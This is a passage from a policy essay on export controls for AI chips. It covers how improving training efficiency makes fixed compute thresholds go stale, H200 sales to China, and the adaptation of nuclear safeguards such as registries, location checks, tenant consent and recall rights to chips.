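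The advantage depends on the buyer having no other supplier. Smugglers can also fill repeat orders, and Huawei will fill more of them if it can increase production. The advantage also depends on what the controller fears. A rival state with a shrinking share of computing power may well be falling behind, but a group that wants one particular capability doesn't need any given share, and its old chips can do more every year as software improves.

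### Why fixed thresholds go stale

Better algorithms and better training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured this for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han combined publicly known training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public data sets from different years, trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

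At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.5 × 10^25 three years from now. A tenant renting 760 H100s, just under the new US threshold for rented compute, would need ten years to perform 10^26 operations but only about a year and a half to perform 1.5 × 10^25.

There are good reasons not to treat 1.9 as a constant. The test runs were ten million times smaller than 10^26 operations, and Patel and Han suspect that selecting data carefully helps large models less. They also argue that the main benefit of better model designs was making much larger training runs possible. That kind of progress makes a large stock of chips more valuable, whereas simply reducing the compute needed also helps people with few chips.

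The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case from OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

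Loss can fall because a developer used better methods or because it used more compute. OpenAI did not publish its figures in a form that separates the two, so the data don't show that algorithms are now improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the much larger stock of chips it had acquired by then. If so, part of the acceleration is a delayed catch-up and won't continue at the same pace.

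Mowshowitz (2026) also notes, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between models, which could distort the comparison. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The older part of the curve may be more useful to a regulator than the steep part. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the finished models improved greatly. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of that improvement to later stages of training and to models that reason at length before answering. A rule based on the size of the pretraining run would have missed most of that improvement.

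OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set shared limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit wouldn't become outdated just because training became more efficient. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The more basic problem for export control is that the exporter has to decide before the chips leave, when the model whose loss would be measured doesn't exist yet.

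A fixed limit on chips therefore becomes stricter in one sense and looser in another. Relative to the rest of the world, 760 H100s shrink 2.5-fold a year, so the limit tightens for a company trying to keep up with the leaders. But what those chips can train grows perhaps 1.9-fold a year, so the limit loosens for someone who wants a fixed capability. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival could raise the threshold over time and lose little. One that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach has to keep lowering the threshold, which would eventually cover ordinary businesses. That government would have to revise its threshold often, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology, according to research summarised in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

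### The H200 as a test case

Nvidia began shipping the H200 chip in 2024, and the US government has allowed some sales of it to China since December 2025. By late 2026 the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell and two behind Rubin, which Nvidia had just begun to ship. If chips became useless as quickly as some arguments about depreciation imply, these sales would hardly matter.

An older chip is mainly slower and less efficient. By the US measure of processing performance, a B200 from the Blackwell generation does the work of about 2.3 H200s. A developer that wants the performance of 10,000 B200s can use 23,000 H200s instead, if it can afford them. At their rated power, the H200s would draw about 16 megawatts before cooling, compared with 10 for the B200s. The extra power would raise costs, but it wouldn't stop a large company in a country with plenty of electricity. SemiAnalysis finds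 that the older H100 can offer the best value for some training work, while the newest linked systems are at their best running large models.

The gap between chip generations is wider for agents, where a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100. The H200's extra memory closes only part of that gap. A Chinese company that bought H200s to serve millions of agents would pay much more per task than an American competitor with GB300s, but it could still serve them.

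Quantity matters more than age. Grunewald's estimate of about 40,000 H200s legally delivered to mainland China can be set beside two larger totals:

| | 40,000 H200s | 1 million H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with China's compute at the end of 2025 | 2% | 50% |
| Compared with the world's compute at the end of 2025 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations | 73 days | 3 days |

The second column is hypothetical. It counts each H200 as one H100, uses the stocks implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and assumes the usual 40 percent utilisation. The smaller number, 40,000 chips, is about four weeks of Huawei's estimated output in 2025, so it would hardly change the balance between the two countries. Yet if one developer had all of those chips, it could complete a very large training run in under three months. An official worried about the national balance could therefore approve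 the sale, while another who accepts the same figures could reasonably refuse it out of concern about a particular model.

A million chips would be important by either standard. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a million H200s would make up 1.8 percent of it at the end of 2026 and 0.3 percent two years later. The buyer would therefore get most of the benefit in the early years, which supporters of strict enforcement consider decisive.

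Rhodium Group forecast a twelvefold US lead in a strict scenario that combines an end to H200 licences with other measures, so the forecast doesn't show how much the licences contribute. If H200 sales stayed near 40,000, they could account for very little of the difference. The case for withdrawing the licences therefore depends mainly on how many more H200s Nvidia would otherwise sell.

Additional chips are more valuable to China than their share of the world total suggests, because China starts from a low base. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The chips would also remain in use long after they stopped affecting the balance between the two countries. If an H200 delivered in 2026 lasts as long as Google's P100s, it will still be running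 in 2035, using software that has improved for nine more years.

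## Nuclear control tools applied to chips

A supplier whose chips may still be running in 2035 has reason to keep some rights over them after the sale. Nuclear suppliers keep such rights through cooperation agreements, which US law requires before American companies can export reactors or fuel. The thirty-year agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in force since 2009, is typical in most respects. Imported material stays under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors account for it and visit the sites that hold it. The UAE needs American consent before passing the material to another country, and the United States can demand the material back if the UAE explodes a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement.

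### Registries and location checks

Material accountancy depends on a fixed dangerous quantity and material that stays dangerous for decades. Neither condition holds for chips, but an auditor can count them exactly, which makes a complete list of them practical.

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identifier and record its owners and locations from the factory to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 assessment of 20 hardware mechanisms, rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. It also notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make the finer generations of chips, so new chips would enter a registry from only a few places.

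A complete list makes spot checks powerful. If a share f of the listed chips is missing and an inspector looks for n of them at random, the chance of discovering a gap is

1 − (1 − f)^n

In Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed, 37 percent of the chips were missing. Checking ten randomly chosen serial numbers would have had a 99 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, a 95 percent chance of detection would require about 300 random checks, whether the company owned 10,000 chips or 100,000.

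The inspector also has to know that the chip in the rack is the one on the list. Printed labels are easy to copy, and the Super Micro indictment alleges that smugglers copied them. Newer chips have a better identifier, a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. A real chip can sign a message with this key, which a dummy server cannot do.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses such keys. The customer installs a small program on its servers, which collects measurements signed by each chip. Nvidia's computers compare these measurements with the expected values and return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Nvidia supports this check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the service can monitor the temperature of an H100 or H200 but can't verify the chip's identity.

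Signed messages can also show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. If the signal travelled by radio at the full speed of light, the limit would be 450 kilometres. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in China. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the signal's speed allows.

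The Georgetown centre CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia's version is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Either would usually be precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The method is also cheap, and one estimate in the 2026 assessment puts the cost of a network of several dozen servers at less than $1 million over several years. Its main weakness is that a skilled attacker might extract a chip's key and use it to respond from somewhere else. A chip that never goes online can't respond, so somebody has to follow up when responses are missing.

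Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing. The software covers more than 100,000 processors. Even if all of them were GB300s, they would make up about 1 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

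Congress may make this company policy a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On December 3, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). It was not yet law on December 5.

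The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, they never said so in writing. Nvidia's later decision to require its own software makes his account easier to believe.

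A more practical worry is that the bill might require very little. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version accepts "periodic on-site audits" as a sufficient mechanism. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. The Commerce Department could still insist on surprise visits, but the committee's version would not require them.

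The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features would give hackers a new way in. The danger depends on the design. Fleet Intelligence can only read data, so an intruder who took it over would learn about a data centre's chips but couldn't use it to switch them off.

### What inspectors can learn

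Nuclear inspection also relies on the assumption that the material's form shows its use. Counting chips gives only an upper limit on the computing their owner has done, so inspectors need other evidence of what the chips computed. The methods for getting it differ greatly in readiness. The 2026 assessment sorts them as follows:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Site visits, cloud billing records, power meters, analysis of customs data |
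| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks by signal timing, customer identity checks |
| Needs research | Counters on the chip that resist tampering, proof of what a training run did, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Large training runs that start only when several parties have signed for them |

The methods that are ready for use are better at detecting that chips are running than at showing what they are running. A power meter can show that a cluster has run at full load for three months, but a climate simulation can produce the same reading, and no one has published a false-alarm rate for such a test. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the users weren't trying to hide what they were doing.

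Proof of training would go further. The developer saves copies of the unfinished weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the copy at the end. Repeating a few intervals out of thousands takes little computation, and a developer could fake the records only by inventing computations that can be reproduced. This is difficult to do without giving the inspector the weights and data. One proposal is to run the check on a computer that both sides trust, but researchers have yet to develop a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

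Baker argued in 2023 that the obstacles to inspecting AI chips could be reduced to a level that states had already accepted for nuclear weapons. Nearly all countries disclose the locations of their civil nuclear sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards. This depended on new ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and the 2026 assessment still lists most of them as needing research.

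Baker also advises starting with simple inspections that need no new technology and strengthening them over time. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, and the IAEA's inspections covered only research reactors before they covered whole countries. States could begin by counting chips and reading power meters, provided they gave inspectors the authority to add better methods later.

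### Consent to new tenants

Requiring the supplier's consent before retransfer works for plutonium because someone new can use the material only if it is moved or handed over. A chip can be used remotely, so it can get a new user while staying in the same rack. If the supplier's consent covered only resale, the buyer could rent all its chips to a company the supplier would not have approved.

Location checks don't help here because the chips are where they should be. Congress has begun to take account of this. A chip-security amendment proposed by Huizenga (2026) would have officials look for ways to verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed", and the word "accessed" extends the search to tenants. The defence package also includes language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, according to Faisal. A full consent clause would go further than the November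 2026 rule by applying to any new tenant the supplier had not approved, whatever its nationality or size.

Nvidia has started to ask for something similar on its own initiative. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds must submit their customers' names and capacity needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Asking before delivery is sensible because the supplier has the most bargaining power then. However, Nvidia has not published the terms, and it also has a commercial interest in knowing who will use its scarcest product. A list drawn up before delivery also goes out of date as customers come and go.

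The number of tenants is a harder problem. Nuclear shipments are rare enough for officials to review individually, whereas a cloud company can have thousands of customers, some of whom rent for an hour. Advance consent, which is already used in nuclear trade, is a partial solution. The United States allowed Japan to reprocess American-obligated fuel at listed plants without asking each time. A chip agreement could similarly pre-approve named tenants and exempt small rentals, leaving officials to examine the rest. It would have to bind tenants who sublet, much as obligations follow uranium from one owner to the next. Otherwise a buyer could lease chips in an approved company's name and let someone else use them.

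### Recalling chips after four years

The American right of return covers the material and equipment supplied, along with any plutonium the buyer has made with them. It assumes that these are physical objects that will still matter when the supplier asks for them. The 2008 agreement with India also requires whoever demands the goods back to pay their fair market value.

Suppose a supplier sells 29,000 H100s on the same terms, for $40,000 each including their share of the server and network, or $1.16 billion in all. Four years later the buyer breaks the agreement and the supplier demands the chips back. If their price has fallen as fast as rents for the older A100, about 18 percent a year, the supplier owes roughly $520 million. The table gives the position at that point and at earlier dates, with the chips at 40 percent utilisation and the world's capacity growing 2.5-fold a year:

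| Recall after | Training runs of 10^26 FLOP the buyer could have finished | Market value left | Share of world compute, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 (91% of one) | 95% | 80% |
| 1 year | 3 | 82% | 40% |
| 2 years | 7 | 67% | 16% |
| 4 years | 14 | 45% | 2.6% |

The supplier pays almost half the original price to remove chips whose share of the world's compute has fallen by more than 97 percent. The buyer keeps the weights of up to fourteen large models and can run a copy of one of them on just 16 other H100s. The buyer loses the capacity to serve some 50 million users, so a recall would hurt a company with a big public service but would have little effect on a laboratory that had bought the chips to train one particular model.

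A drafter might try to extend the right of return to the weights, just as the nuclear clause covers plutonium made in a supplied reactor. A promise to delete every copy would have some legal force, but no inspector could confirm that the buyer had deleted them all.

The right to take chips back is most useful before they have been used much. Nvidia can reportedly reclaim chips if the data centre intended for them falls behind schedule, a commercial term that applies early enough to be useful. Once chips have been used heavily, a supplier can do more by refusing new chips and spare parts than by retrieving old ones.

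Chips could also carry a licence that expires. In one scheme described in the 2026 assessment, a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance unless the supplier renews its licence, so nobody has to retrieve the chip. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests that such licences are commercially workable. They are less workable politically, because few governments will want to depend on hardware that a foreign power can turn off. Nvidia advertises that its processors have no kill switches, hardware tracking or backdoors. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but no one has worked out the details.

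### Agreements that outlast the chips

The UAE agreement's thirty-year term suits nuclear material, which will be as dangerous when the term ends in 2039 as it was in 2009. If the two governments had also signed a chip agreement in 2009, they might have based it on Nvidia's Tesla C1060, then a leading processor for scientific computing, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 30. A limit of 12,000,000 TPP, the current threshold for rented compute, would have allowed 400,000 of those cards, enough for any customer at the time, but 200 GB300s reach it today.

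Negotiators would have to agree whether a limit should rise or fall before they could make it adjust automatically. A limit of 12,000,000 TPP would have to rise to about 190 million in three years to hold a buyer's share of world compute steady, if world compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If training methods keep improving 1.9-fold a year, the limit would instead have to fall to about 1.7 million over the same period to keep a fixed capability out of reach.

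It is therefore better to put the numbers in an annex that the parties must renew every two years or so, separate from the rights to inspect, approve tenants and receive reports, which can run for decades. If the parties fail to agree on new numbers, the old ones could lapse or stay in force, and the choice between the two would decide who gains from delay. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already works in a similar way, revising its equipment lists without renegotiating any treaty.

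American law is moving towards short terms for chips. The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, close to the life of a chip generation, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The fast turnover of chips also causes problems for controls that depend on new hardware. The 2026 assessment cites an estimate that counters and similar features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies had begun in April 2026, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034, on chips whose specifications nobody can write into an agreement now.

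### Where chips are easier to control than uranium

New chips quickly come to supply most of the world's compute, so a feature built into every new chip would soon cover most of it without a recall of older chips. Controls on uranium lack this advantage because new uranium doesn't make old stocks obsolete.

The few manufacturers of AI chips can also design a chip to identify itself, and perhaps to limit what it does, which nobody can do with a metal. The 2026 assessment describes a proposal by the researcher Petrie to scatter thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each of which would stop part of the chip from working when its permission runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat the circuits in hardware, because changing the software wouldn't be enough.

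Not every such feature would achieve its purpose. US officials asked for comments on limiting chips to exchanging data at 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group, to stop buyers from assembling small lots into a large training cluster. That equals 8 gigabits per second, more than the 2 to 5 gigabits per second of the links over which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions. Training over such links has yet to be shown at the largest scale, but a limit that takes years to reach the market would be unlikely to stop it.

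The advantage also depends on who makes the chips. If buyers find the control features on American chips annoying enough, they will look for Chinese chips without them, and a registry of Nvidia products will cover less of the market. Identifiers and location checks are safer to start with because honest buyers give up very little by accepting them. Buyers would give up much more with off-switches, and would accept them only if they were very worried or had no other supplier.

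### The approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two Gulf companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Each allotment is equivalent to about 87,500 H100s and could perform 10^26 operations in 33 days. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor, but did not publish them. American export licences are generally confidential, so much of what the UAE promised about chips is not public, unlike its promises about uranium.

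| | Public | Not in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Quantity, general security and reporting duties, monitoring by BIS | Registry, location checks, surprise visits, any right of recall |
| Tenants | Access rules for one campus in Abu Dhabi, and the general US rule of November 2026 | Who approves other tenants, and whether they may sublet |
| Weights | No specific condition | Limits on copying, moving or publishing them |

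The rules on tenants are the most developed. When the US and UAE governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, they said its compute would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. This arrangement resembles the advance consent that Japan received for reprocessing, but it does not specify which customers the providers may serve. The Saudi approval came with no comparable public statement.

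The November 2026 rule sets a minimum restriction where the licences don't specify one. A data centre with 35,000 GB300s could rent about 200 of them, or 0.6 percent, to companies headquartered in China before it needed a further licence. The most useful thing the Commerce Department could disclose is whether G42 and Humain accepted a stricter limit, such as a ban on all Chinese tenants. It could do so without revealing prices or security arrangements.

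Model weights can be exposed in two ways. An American company that rents chips in the Gulf has to keep its model on machines in somebody else's building. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft was considering a separate, locked area for the chips and weights in its own work with G42. A Gulf company that trains its own model may want to release the weights publicly, as G42 did when it helped release the open-weight model K2 Think in September 2025.
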